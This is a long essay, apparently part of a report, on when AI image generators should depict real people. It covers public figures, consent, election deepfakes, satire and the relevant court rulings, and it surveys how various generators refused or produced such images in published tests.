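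Some advertisements require more than the user's word that the friend has agreed. If the friend would appear nearly naked or as a patient with an embarrassing illness, a mistake about consent would be much worse, so the company should ask the friend directly or decline. If the advertisement shows the friend slimmer after taking a pill the friend has never tried, the company should refuse even if the friend has agreed, because the friend cannot consent on behalf of the customers the advertisement would deceive.

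## Public figures

Newspapers print photographs of presidents and film stars without permission, and cartoonists draw them in situations they would hate. Few people think this wrongs them, although doing the same to a private colleague might. Public figures therefore seem to give up some claims over how they are depicted that other people keep. Which claims they give up depends on how they became public figures and why the public is entitled to look at them.

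### Four kinds of public figure

Politicians and senior officials hold power over other people. Entertainers and athletes have usually sought attention and earn money from it, but they lack that kind of power. Some people are in the news for a short time because of something they chose to do, such as leading a strike. Others become famous against their will, like the survivor of a shooting or someone filmed by a stranger while falling down an escalator.

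Some people are hard to classify as public or private figures. Richard Jewell was a security guard who found a bomb at the 1996 Atlanta Olympics and helped move people away from it. Newspapers then reported that the FBI suspected him of planting it, though he was innocent. Jewell had not chosen to become a suspect, but when he sued the Atlanta newspaper, a Georgia appeals court held in 2001 that he was a public figure in that controversy, partly because he had chosen to give interviews about the bombing.

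The maker of an image generator cannot review each person's case individually. A filter for well-known names or faces would treat someone known for surviving a shooting like a film star, because it detects only how famous people are. A company that gives public figures less protection should therefore do so only for people it has good reason to think hold office or have sought fame, and treat everyone else as private.

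### Accountability, exposure and the public interest

People need to be able to criticise the officials whose decisions they live under, and those officials should not get to choose how. This accountability argument removes much of a politician's say over how their work is portrayed. It applies partly to a billionaire who lobbies governments, barely to a singer, and not at all to a politician's young child.

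Even for politicians, the accountability argument covers only pictures that relate to how they use power. A pornographic deepfake of Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, gives Italians no information about how she governs. A false endorsement makes accountability harder, because voters need to know politicians' positions to hold them to those positions.

People can foresee a risk without agreeing to it, which weakens another argument, that those who seek fame accept what comes with it. An actor on a red carpet has accepted photographs, gossip and rude remarks about the outfit. Women who stand for election know that somebody may make sexual fakes of them, but if standing counted as acceptance, entering politics would be a greater burden for women than for men. Similarly, an actor who performs a nude scene has agreed only to that scene.

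The argument that public figures chose exposure is also a poor defence of false endorsements. Fame makes a celebrity's endorsement valuable, and celebrities normally decide whether to give one. In 2024 Donald Trump's site carried AI images that falsely showed Taylor Swift endorsing him. Swift then endorsed his opponent. In a statement quoted in *2024 election ai generated disinformation*, she wrote that the fake had led her to conclude she should be "very transparent" about how she planned to vote. She could reach more people than almost anyone else, so the fake probably did little lasting damage to her reputation. But it put pressure on her to discuss her vote, which other citizens can keep private.

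The public may also be entitled to see a picture because of what it can learn from it, whoever is shown. Examples include a photograph of a minister asleep during a crisis meeting and one of an unknown passenger being dragged off an aeroplane. This argument supports genuine pictures much better than fakes, since a deepfake of the minister asleep is no evidence that he slept. An invented picture can still express an opinion or illustrate an idea, as parody does, which is a good reason to allow many pictures of politicians. But the opinion rarely depends on anyone believing the picture is real, and it is hard to think of a public debate that requires a realistic sexual fake of a participant.

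### Two legal answers

American and European courts have treated public figures differently. In 1960 the *New York Times* printed an advertisement seeking money for the civil rights movement. It contained several small errors, such as overstating how often police had arrested Martin Luther King Jr. L. B. Sullivan, a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, who supervised the police, sued for libel. The advertisement did not name him, but a jury awarded him $500,000.

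The Supreme Court overturned the libel award in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). It held that public officials can win damages for a false statement about their official conduct only if they prove that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. People who argue freely about politics will make mistakes, and if each mistake could ruin them, many would say nothing. The Court later extended the rule to other public figures. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), it explained that public figures have usually accepted the risk of scrutiny and can reply to falsehoods more effectively than private people can.

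*Sullivan* mainly protects people who make mistakes, so it supports a permissive policy on fakes of politicians less than it may seem to. A user who requests a photograph of an arrest that never happened knows the arrest is invented. If the user then publishes the picture as genuine, that is a knowing falsehood, for which *Sullivan* leaves officials a remedy. The ruling is more helpful to a user who labels the picture as invented, because that user has not lied.

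The European cases concern Princess Caroline of Monaco, whose married name is von Hannover. German magazines printed photographs of her shopping, riding and holidaying. German courts held that, as a figure of contemporary history, she had to tolerate most pictures taken in public places. In *Von Hannover v. Germany* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights disagreed. It noted that she held no office. Its decisive test was whether the photographs contributed to a debate of general interest, and it thought they only satisfied curiosity.

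She lost a second case in 2012. The photograph in that case showed her and her husband on a skiing holiday, but it accompanied an article about how the family was behaving while her father, the reigning prince, was ill. The Court accepted that his illness was a matter of general interest. It also considered how well known she was, how she had dealt with the press before, what the picture showed and how the photographer had obtained it.

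The European question, whether a picture contributes to debate, is useful to an image maker because a filter can inspect the picture. It also protects parts of an entertainer's life from depiction. But somebody has to decide which pictures contribute to debate. Judges give public reasons and losing parties can appeal, while a company's classifier may return only an error message. A company's mistakes would do the most damage to political speech when the pictures show officials, so for them it is safer to follow *Sullivan* and refuse only what the user apparently means to pass off as fact. A company can reasonably apply a stricter standard to pictures of entertainers.

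### The president's arrest

Request 3, for a fake photograph of a sitting president being arrested, has a close precedent. In March 2023 Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, used the image generator Midjourney to make pictures of police arresting Donald Trump, who was then out of office. Higgins said how he had made them, but others reposted them without the explanation, and the pictures reached millions.

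A president can deny a fake picture within minutes, and broadcasters will carry the denial, but a voter already queuing at a polling station may not hear it before voting.

Sometimes the person imitated has little at stake. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a fake Joe Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary. According to PolitiFact, the man who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, and the political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. The calls wronged Biden, but the voters who believed them stood to lose their vote. In *Artificial Intelligence and Elections*, Howard describes how a foreign government could similarly target members of one party or ethnic group with a deepfake of an election official giving false instructions about how to vote.

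This danger is easy to exaggerate. PolitiFact notes that the robocall stood out partly because nobody repeated it, and that AI did not drive two of the biggest false stories of the 2024 campaign. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence on AI and elections, cites a survey in which 84% of people in eight countries were concerned about fake AI content, but this measures worry rather than damage. Any one fake arrest is very unlikely to change an election result. Still, even a small risk can justify refusing the photograph, because the user gives up little by accepting an obvious illustration instead.

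Neither offence nor dignity gives a good reason to refuse the picture. The control account does, but it wrongly makes the answer depend on the president's consent. If the president's own campaign wanted the picture so that it could raise money from outraged supporters, the president would have consented, but the picture would deceive donors and voters just as badly. The company should refuse in both cases because the picture would deceive people.

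A pure control account would also block pictures that deceive nobody. For example, a documentary maker might want to reconstruct a meeting at which a president accepted a bribe, known from sworn testimony but not captured on camera. Even if the film labeled the scene as a reconstruction, the president would refuse permission, though he would license a scene of himself comforting flood victims. If companies enforced such choices, image generators would produce mostly flattering pictures of people in power.

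### OpenAI's opt-out list

OpenAI gives public figures a limited version of this veto. When the company stopped blocking depictions of adult public figures in March 2025, it created a list for people who did not want its models to depict them. Joanne Jang explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that OpenAI wanted its rules to apply equally to everyone and did not want to decide who was "important enough" to protect, so anyone the models could depict would be able to opt out.

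One advantage of the list is that it avoids sorting people by status, which Jewell's case shows is hard. It also lets users make the many harmless pictures of famous people that their subjects will never think about. If OpenAI had to ask every footballer first, a child could not put one on a birthday card.

However, OpenAI treats people who have not joined the list as if they had given permission. A film star with an agent may have stayed off the list deliberately, but the survivor of a shooting has probably never heard of it. Most people would look for such a list only after someone had made a picture that upset them. They would then have to make the same request elsewhere, since OpenAI's list does not bind Google or Amazon, let alone someone running a downloaded model at home.

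Putting a name on an opt-out list also does little for someone the model can depict only from an uploaded photograph. To protect that person, the company would have to recognise their face, so they would have to supply a picture of it to opt out. One reader asked Jang in a comment what she thought about opt-outs for "normal" figures.

For politicians, the list creates a different problem. If OpenAI honours every request in full, an incumbent could opt out of cartoons as well as fake photographs. If only the incumbent opted out, users could mock the challenger but not the person in power. The list also does not protect voters from fakes of candidates who have not signed up.

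Allowing depictions unless the person opts out is a reasonable default for entertainers in harmless, non-commercial scenes. Sexual images and endorsements should require permission beforehand, however famous the person is. Politicians should not be able to opt out of obviously unreal pictures of themselves.

### What image generators refuse

Companies used to refuse far more pictures of politicians. In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* reported that four leading tools produced election disinformation in 41% of tests. One of the test prompts, quoted in Raw Story's *AI tools still permitting political disinformation creation, NGO warns*, was for a photo of Trump "sadly sitting in a jail cell", which is close to request 3. ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Image Creator blocked every prompt about candidates, according to Verdict, while Midjourney produced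 disinformation in 65% of its test runs.

That August, ChatGPT's rules still prohibited images of political figures (Michigan Public, 2024). In the month before the election, OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the candidates on the two main tickets (Greene et al., 2025). This figure doesn't measure how much deception OpenAI prevented, because a blanket rule refuses a birthday greeting from Kamala Harris as well as a fake arrest.

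By October 2025 the picture had changed. The Tow Center, a research centre at Columbia Journalism School, asked six image and video generators to show fifteen politicians, technology leaders and other public figures at a protest. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) gives these results:

| Generator | Result |
|---|---|
| Grok | Refused none of the fifteen |
| Meta AI | Refused only Taylor Swift |
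| ChatGPT | Allowed about half, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York |
| Gemini | Had recently begun to allow realistic pictures of several figures, including Trump, Joe Biden and Swift |
| Sora | Showed only people who had opted in |

Neither Grok nor Meta AI refused to draw Zohran Mamdani, one of the mayoral candidates, but neither model could produce a good likeness. OpenAI explained the difference between its two products by saying that very realistic video and audio raise concerns about likeness, misuse and deception. The distinction is sensible, though a news-style photograph can also deceive.

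A protest is a mild test because most politicians would suffer little from being shown at one, although a picture of a mayor at a rally for a cause she opposes is a kind of false endorsement. Meta AI refused to depict one entertainer and none of the politicians. This is consistent with the accountability argument, but a single refusal may be an accident.

Sony's AI research group tested how image models handle requests for entertainers more systematically in March 2026. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) sent fourteen models the same prompts, some of which asked plainly for "a depiction of" a named celebrity. Runway's Gen-4 Image and Amazon's Nova Canvas and Titan Image G2 refused nearly all the prompts that named a celebrity. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, refused none of them. Google's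 Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 refused at most about 5%.

Other prompts described a celebrity's appearance without giving a name. On average the models refused 4% to 6% of these, depending on how the description was written, though Titan Image G2 refused 18% to 39%. Low refusal rates matter less here, because an automated detector recognised a celebrity in the pictures from only 7% or 8% of such prompts. Those two figures are rough, since the detector was right only about two-thirds of the time in a separate trial.

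A plain portrait of Julia Roberts harms nobody, offends nobody and does not degrade her, so the highest refusal rate should not be read as the best score. A company that refuses the portrait is applying something like Sturino's property theory, or is worried about being sued. A company that allows it may have a careful policy on harm or no policy at all, and neutral prompts cannot distinguish the two. OpenAI and others have also released newer models since March.

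The Brennan Center's tests bear more directly on the harm that fakes can do to voters. In the spring of 2026, all six generators it tested made fake election material. In October, Ahmed and Doyle found real improvement at only one company; two others had made convincing fakes easier to produce, and the rest had changed little, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

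Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that ChatGPT, which had occasionally produced realistic fakes in the spring, now consistently answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. When asked for a fake Department of Homeland Security memo, ChatGPT's faster version drew a cartoon of one and its slower version refused. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled. Gemini's pictures no longer carried a visible watermark, but EconoTimes notes that they kept an invisible one.

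Grok told the testers that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. A chatbot can be wrong about its own rules, so this is weak evidence of xAI's policy, but it fits Grok's results in the Tow Center's test.

ChatGPT's cartoons are the partial refusal that the harm account recommends for request 3. But some election fakes don't show politicians. Ahmed describes images of a stranger stuffing ballots into a drop box and of a raid on a voter registration drive. These images need not show any real person, so the control and dignity accounts don't apply to them, yet they could mislead voters as badly as a fake image of a president. Election rules that covered only real people would not cover these images.

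### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI heavily in the American midterm elections of November 2026. In September, the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted 164 advertisements made or enhanced with AI, up from 33 in May. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the group had found 220 by October 11. Sponsors had spent more than $137 million on them, compared with less than $50,000 in 2024. Republican campaigns and committees accounted for 81% of the advertisements and 88% of the spending.

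More than 70% of the AI-generated political advertisements did not disclose the use of AI. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers found some of the advertisements by searching for disclaimers, and undisclosed ones are easier to miss. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, reports that no federal rule covered AI in political advertising. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the gaps in disclosure on a patchwork of state laws.

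Many of these advertisements don't involve anyone's likeness, since the count includes those that used AI in place of stock footage of a handshake. Andrew Cuomo's advertisement for the 2025 New York mayoral race showed him driving a subway train and washing skyscraper windows. He had agreed to it and CJR thought it was obviously AI, so there was little reason to refuse to generate it.

Republicans have used AI in attack advertisements to show opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, mentions advertisements featuring defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card. An advertisement that shows a candidate dining with Clinton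 may imply an alliance that does not exist, and it uses Clinton's face as well as the candidate's.

In the Texas Senate race, Ken Paxton's campaign released an advertisement showing an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue about God and gender. Talarico said he had tried to ban such deepfakes "because they are misleading", a complaint made for voters at least as much as for himself.

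Paxton's campaign was entitled to attack Talarico's views on religion because he was a candidate. It could have quoted him or had an actor read his words. The accountability argument supports both, because they help voters judge what he thinks. Inventing a speech for him makes that harder, unless viewers can easily tell that it is invented. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, warned that advertisements may influence even voters who recognise them as AI. An image maker should therefore help a campaign criticise its opponent, but decline to produce realistic footage of the opponent saying things they never said when the campaign intends viewers to believe the words are real.

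## Satire

An invented speech can mislead voters about a candidate, but it can also be a joke that everyone watching understands. The user in request 4 wants a realistic parody of a candidate giving an absurd speech, and intends it as a joke. Satire criticises people or institutions by ridiculing them, often through exaggeration or irony. Parody imitates a familiar style or work for comic effect. Satirists often use parody, such as a fake campaign advertisement that mocks a candidate.

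### Mockery, unreality and realism

People who argue about satirical deepfakes often confuse three properties. A video may mock somebody, its audience may understand that the events in it never happened, and it may look or sound like a real recording. A video can have any one of these without the others.

*Deepfakes and Dishonesty* (Flattery and Miller, 2024) discusses a 2019 video that put the actor Steve Buscemi's face on Jennifer Lawrence's body. The mismatch made the video obviously fake, however good the technical work was. A 2022 deepfake of Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender also looked real, at least to a casual viewer, but it contained no joke and its makers wanted people to believe it. A newspaper cartoon of a president as a toddler mocks its target without looking real.

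Realism can make a joke funnier. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a conservative commentator who posts as "Mr Reagan", published a parody advertisement for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024), the video showed clips of Harris while an AI copy of her voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire" and professed ignorance and incompetence. The joke was that Harris seemed to be admitting what her opponents said about her, so it depended on people recognising her voice.

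The same realism can deceive people when someone shares the video out of context. A title, a label or the name of a comedy account may show that a video is a joke, but a ten-second clip can circulate without any of them. Absurd content is more likely to remain clear in a clip, but only if nearly every part of the video is absurd. In 2018 a Flemish socialist party released a deepfake of Donald Trump urging Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement. At the end, the fake Trump said that climate change was fake, "just like this video", but anyone who stopped watching before that sentence missed the disclosure. Some viewers believed the video even though it was crude.

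Satire misled people before AI. After the comedian Tina Fey impersonated the vice-presidential candidate Sarah Palin in 2008, many people thought Palin herself had said Fey's line about seeing Russia from her house. If a company refused every parody that might confuse somebody, it would hold AI satire to a standard that television comedy has never met.

### When a parody is dishonest

Flattery and Miller offer a way to separate honest parodies from dishonest ones. On their account, people act dishonestly when they intentionally misrepresent the facts as they see them, in a setting where they think others expect facts. A novelist who invents a conversation between two real kings is not dishonest, because readers know that novels are fiction. An obviously absurd deepfake also creates a setting where people don't expect facts. Even a believable deepfake can be honest if its maker posts it in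 a forum that everyone knows is for fakes, unless the maker hopes it will spread to people who will think it is real.

Who is responsible depends on what each person knows and intends:

- Someone who makes a deepfake in order to deceive people acts dishonestly even before posting it. Flattery and Miller doubt that making one is dishonest if the maker never plans to show it to anybody, although it may be wrong for other reasons.
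- Someone who knows that a video is fake and passes it on without caring whether people believe it is also dishonest. Flattery and Miller compare this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshitting, which is speaking without any concern for the truth.
- Someone who shares a deepfake believing that it is real is mistaken but not dishonest.
- Merely watching a deepfake is very unlikely to be dishonest.

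Flattery and Miller hold that a label makes a deepfake honest only if the satirist adds it to prevent deception and believes it will work. A satirist who adds small print only to satisfy a regulator, while hoping to fool a few voters, lacks that purpose. They argue that a satirist who expects other people to crop out the label may also be dishonest. If the video was meant for the general public, the people who see the cropped copy are part of the intended audience.

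The argument about cropping is too strict. A satirist may foresee that some people will see a cropped copy, but does not want them to be deceived, and the joke works without deceiving them. If foreseeing confusion were enough to make someone dishonest, almost every popular satirist would be. Flattery and Miller could accept this, because they think dishonesty is sometimes permissible, as when families lied to the Gestapo about the Jews they were hiding. But then calling a parody dishonest does little to help a company decide whether to make it. Kirkpatrick more plausibly blames whoever distributes a misleading clip, although a satirist who could easily have prevented the confusion is still careless.

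The company that generates the video is not telling viewers anything, so it is not dishonest in this sense. But it can still be complicit in a user's dishonesty. If the user writes that the "parody" has to convince voters by Tuesday, the company knows the user is calling it a parody only as an excuse.

### Whether labels work

A satirist's belief that a label will prevent deception is reasonable only if labels do so in practice. Clark and Lewandowsky tested warnings in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026). In three experiments, about 670 participants in total watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some first read a warning that this particular video was fake. Most of them still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt, including many who said they believed the warning.

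Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the way they framed the task may explain part of this result. Participants who had just watched a confession may have thought the researchers were asking what happened in the video. A stranger's confession also differs from a politician's absurd speech because participants knew nothing else about the stranger. Voters know a good deal about a candidate and can recognise a promise to invade the Moon as a joke without a label.

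Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found that general warnings about deepfakes did not help people spot manipulated political videos. The warnings made people more likely to dismiss videos as fake, including real ones.

These studies are a good reason not to rely on a label when a video contains a believable lie. They are a weaker reason to refuse satire, because satirists usually want to change viewers' opinions of a politician rather than their beliefs about what the politician did. If a viewer knows that a speech is invented but still concludes from it that the candidate is pompous, the parody has influenced the viewer without deceiving them.

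### Laws against election deepfakes

California's legislature tried to deal with deceptive parodies by requiring labels. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom, who had publicly denounced Kohls's video, signed AB 2839, which covered digitally created or altered media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. The law banned distributing such media if it showed a candidate doing or saying something that never happened and was likely to damage the candidate's reputation or chances of election. Such parody was legal only with a label of a prescribed size. Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom's office insisted satire was still "alive and well in California".

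Kohls sued within minutes of the signing, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a history of the case by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him. Judge John Mendez suspended the law that October and struck it down in August 2025. He gave his reasoning in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025).

1. The law restricted speech because of its topic and viewpoint. It punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one.
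2. California could therefore defend the law only by showing that it served a compelling interest in the least restrictive way.
3. Protecting elections from deepfakes is a compelling interest. Mendez cited the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire.
4. California had less restrictive options. It could have banned only false statements about when and where to vote, for example, or allowed only candidates who had suffered actual harm to sue. Instead, anybody who received a deceptive video could sue.
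5. The exception for parody did not save the law, because the label would often have filled the whole screen. Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke".

California argued that the law did not apply to Kohls, since nobody would mistake satire for an authentic record. But the state had conceded earlier in the case that a voter could have thought the Harris video was real. Kohls had labelled it as parody, though not in the way the law required. His video therefore mocked Harris, sounded real and left some viewers unsure whether it was real, and the law did not clearly distinguish between these properties.

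A companion law, AB 2655, required large online platforms to remove or label certain election deepfakes and to respond to users' reports within 36 hours. Mendez ruled against it on August 5, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). He held that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

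California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026. *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) addresses only Section 230 and AB 2655, although other challengers also make free speech arguments against AB 2655. The court may therefore decide the appeal without ruling on satire. Nothing in the briefs suggests that California is trying to revive AB 2839.

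Montana's 2025 law had a broader exception for satire, but it also had problems. Within 60 days of voting, people may not distribute an election message that they know, or should know, is a deepfake. *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock* (Ibrahim, 2026) describes mailers from a political committee run by Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, with doctored pictures of politicians holding pride flags and wearing pronoun badges. Jennifer Carlson, a Republican state representative shown with a flag, complained that the mailer was meant to damage her reputation or deceive voters. In August 2026 the state's commissioner of political practices dismissed the complaints because the mailers were "humorous or outlandish" enough to count as satire.

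That decision is debatable. A voter who knows Carlson's record may see the picture as a joke about her being too moderate, but others may conclude that she campaigns with a pride flag. Because the picture is mocking in both cases, an exception for anything "humorous" can protect a false claim about a candidate's position.

In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters found that Bartel and the committee were likely to win their free speech case and issued a preliminary injunction. Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* that the injunction stops officials from enforcing the law against AI-generated advertisements by Bartel and his committee. It does not protect other campaigns, and it is not a final ruling on the law.

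The First Amendment restrains governments, so none of these rulings requires a company to generate parody. But Mendez's objection to one-sidedness also applies to companies. A fake video of a candidate rescuing a child from a flood could mislead voters as badly as one of the candidate taking a bribe. If a company refuses only "compromising" fakes, it helps candidates deceive voters about their virtues and makes it harder for critics to mock them.

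### Two rulings on sexual mockery

A parody can be objectionable even when it deceives nobody. Courts in Germany and the United States reached opposite results in cases about sexual mockery of well-known men, decided within a year of each other.

In the early 1980s the German magazine *konkret* published drawings by Rainer Hachfeld that showed Franz Josef Strauss, the premier of Bavaria, as a pig copulating with other pigs, some of them in judges' robes. The point was that Strauss enjoyed using a compliant judiciary for his own ends. A criminal court convicted Hachfeld of insult, and he complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the conviction violated his artistic freedom.

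The Constitutional Court rejected Hachfeld's complaint in 1987. It accepted that the drawings were art and that satire exaggerates, so it separated their message from the form he gave it. It said that judges should allow satirists more freedom over form than over message, and that people in public life have to put up with being drawn as animals. But the Court thought that these drawings, by showing Strauss in a sexual act, attacked the most private part of a person's life and were meant to strip him of his human dignity. It held that artistic freedom could not justify such an attack, however great the drawings' political value.

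This is the dignity account in its absolute form. The ruling also helps explain how satirists can draw politicians as animals without always degrading them, which is a hard case for that account. A drawing of a minister as a fox comments on how the minister behaves in politics, but the Court thought that Hachfeld's drawings presented Strauss himself as bestial.

*Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the American case, arose from a parody of Jerry Falwell, a television preacher and conservative campaigner. *Hustler* had imitated a series of drinks advertisements in which celebrities talked about their "first time". In its invented interview, Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. The magazine told readers in small print at the bottom of the page not to take it seriously. A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim, finding that nobody could reasonably have understood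 the parody as fact, but awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress.

The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It reasoned that political cartoonists have always tried to wound their targets, and that no clear principle separates *Hustler*'s parody from better cartoons. If juries could punish "outrageous" speech, they could punish opinions they disliked. A public figure can therefore win damages for such a parody only by showing that it contains a false statement of fact, made knowingly or recklessly.

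The Court's reasoning rejects the offence account and is closest to a version of the harm account that focuses on deception. It does not fit the harm account perfectly, since serious distress can set back a person's interests. A harm theorist could still accept the result by arguing that the value of public debate outweighs Falwell's distress.

Neither court considered a realistic picture of a sexual act. If a user asked an AI model to turn *Hustler*'s interview into a lifelike video of Falwell with his mother, the German court's objection would be at least as strong. The American ruling would protect the video less than it protected the magazine, because some viewers could mistake it for fact. A company can therefore refuse to make the video without choosing between the two courts.

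The courts disagree about crude sexual cartoons, and a company has good reason to follow the German court here. The best argument in *Falwell* is that "outrageous" is too vague a test, since people could use it to punish opinions. A rule against sexual pictures of real people who have not agreed to them is much clearer, and it applies equally to politicians of every party. Hachfeld could also have criticised Strauss's influence over judges by drawing a pig in a judge's wig, although this would have lost some of the shock, which was part of his point. But Hachfeld was convicted of a crime, while a user whom a company refuses can still draw the picture by hand. Someone can therefore support the refusal and think that the German court should have quashed the conviction.

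### The parody speech

Request 4 has no sexual content, so the answer depends mostly on the speech. Suppose first that the candidate promises to abolish Mondays and appoint a horse as finance minister.

The harm account supports making this video because almost any ten-second clip of it would still be ridiculous, so viewers would recognise the parody without the label. Now suppose the user asks for another parody, in which the candidate calmly announces a plan to cut pensions. The user finds this absurd because the candidate has always promised the opposite, but viewers who do not follow politics closely could believe it. The experiments on warnings suggest that even a label they noticed might not fully correct the impression, so the company should decline to make a realistic version of this speech.

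On the offence account, either speech may anger the candidate's supporters, but the value of political expression outweighs their anger. *Falwell* adds a practical reason to discount that anger. People find mockery of their own side more outrageous than mockery of their opponents, so a company that relied on complaints would measure how well organised each party's supporters were.

The dignity account gives no reason to object to the speech about the horse. That speech ridicules the candidate as a politician and leaves their intimate life alone, the distinction the German court drew. The pensions speech does not degrade the candidate either, so the dignity account would not explain what is wrong with it.

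Only the control account supports a serious objection to the harmless version, which is that the candidate has not agreed to appear. The strength of that objection depends on whether a theory of control can accommodate satire.

### Drawn and generated caricatures

Kirkpatrick tries to allow for satire by distinguishing between depicting people and simulating them. An animator's crude caricature only depicts a politician, so the politician has no grounds to complain about it.

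This defence does not seem to cover request 4. The model generates the candidate's performance from what it has learned about their face and voice, and the user draws nothing. Kirkpatrick also denies that labelling a simulation excuses it. His theory therefore permits an animator's cartoon of the horse speech but counts a clearly labelled AI video of the same speech as a wrong against the candidate.

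Kirkpatrick says only that violating someone's authority is part of what makes a deepfake wrong, so he could reply that a parody's political value outweighs the wrong. That would give the right answer, but the answer would then depend mostly on the weighing, and his theory does not explain how to do it. He could also point out that satirists can still draw. This is true of professional cartoonists, but most people cannot draw a recognisable politician or afford to hire somebody who can. AI image generators are attractive partly because they let these people make satire too.

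Impressionists are a harder problem for Kirkpatrick. Fey wore Palin's hairstyle and glasses, copied her voice, and put words in her mouth before an audience of millions. Palin had no more say in this than the candidate has in request 4. Kirkpatrick could answer that viewers could see Fey was performing, whereas a deepfake hides whoever is behind it. But hiding the performer matters mainly because viewers might then think the politician was really speaking. A clear label or an absurd script can prevent that mistake, yet Kirkpatrick holds that the wrong remains even then.

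This counts against using his view as a general guide to satire. A candidate who has to tolerate an excellent impression has little additional reason to object to an equally obvious AI parody. This problem does not affect a narrower control account such as Benn's, which requires consent for sexual pictures. That account also explains why the candidate could object to a sexual parody even if an artist spent a month drawing it by hand.

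### Offering an unreal style instead

When a realistic parody is too risky, a company can offer a cartoon, a puppet or a caricature instead of refusing outright. This is usually better than a refusal because the user can still make the political point, and nobody can easily pass the result off as a recording. It also helps when the company cannot tell whether the user is joking, because a satirist can often use the cartoon, while somebody who wants to fool voters gets little from it.

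Offering a cartoon instead can still weaken a parody. Kohls's video parodied a campaign advertisement, and a cartoon does not look much like one. A company that insisted on cartoons for every politician would rule out jokes that depend on a familiar face behaving strangely, including many that would fool nobody. It should therefore offer cartoons only in place of parodies that people could plausibly believe.

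An unreal style also fails to solve some problems, as these examples show.

| Parody of a candidate | Realistic video | Cartoon |
|---|---|---|
| Promises to appoint a horse as finance minister | Make it, with a label | Make it |
| Calmly announces a pension cut the candidate opposes | Refuse | Make it |
| Tells supporters to vote on the wrong day | Refuse | Refuse if voters could believe the date |
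| Has sex with a pig | Refuse | Refuse |

A false polling date can mislead people whether it appears in a realistic depiction of a candidate or in a cartoon. A sexual cartoon degrades the candidate even though nobody thinks it is real, as Hachfeld's drawings degraded their subject.

The style has to apply to the sound as well. If a company drew the pensions speech as a cartoon but gave it an exact copy of the candidate's voice, someone could circulate the audio without the pictures. The New Hampshire robocall had no pictures. A cartoon candidate should therefore speak in an exaggerated voice or one that clearly belongs to somebody else.

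## Making a refusal rule when the facts cannot be checked

Whether a parody is dishonest can depend on whether the satirist hopes to fool anyone, and an advertisement wrongs the friend it depicts if the friend did not agree to it. An image generator cannot check either fact, so its maker needs a rule based on what the system can observe and must accept that the rule will sometimes give the wrong answer.

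### What the system can see

| Fact | Where it matters | What the system has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in the picture | Harm, dignity and control | Famous names and faces; an unknown face could be anyone's, including the user's |
| Whether they agreed | Control above all, but also harm and dignity | Usually only the user's word |
| What the picture is for | Harm and offence | Whatever the user mentions |
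| Who will see it | Harm and offence | Usually nothing, unless the service posts the picture itself |
| Whether they have a public role | Exceptions for political speech | Fame, which is not the same as holding office |

The dignity account relies least on hidden facts because it depends mostly on the picture itself. A filter can usually detect whether a picture is sexual, looks like a photograph or shows someone on a leash. Applying the account still requires knowing about consent, however, to distinguish a couple's private game from an attack on a neighbour.

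A company could identify more people by matching every uploaded face against a database. But to protect people's control over their faces this way, it would have to collect the faces of people who had never heard of it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid customers from using its services for facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them.

A company usually cannot tell whether the person depicted consented, so it has to decide what to assume. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, considered such a case in *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*. In September 2025, an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Another user complained that the video was AI-generated and impersonated a friend without her consent. The friend had already closed her account.

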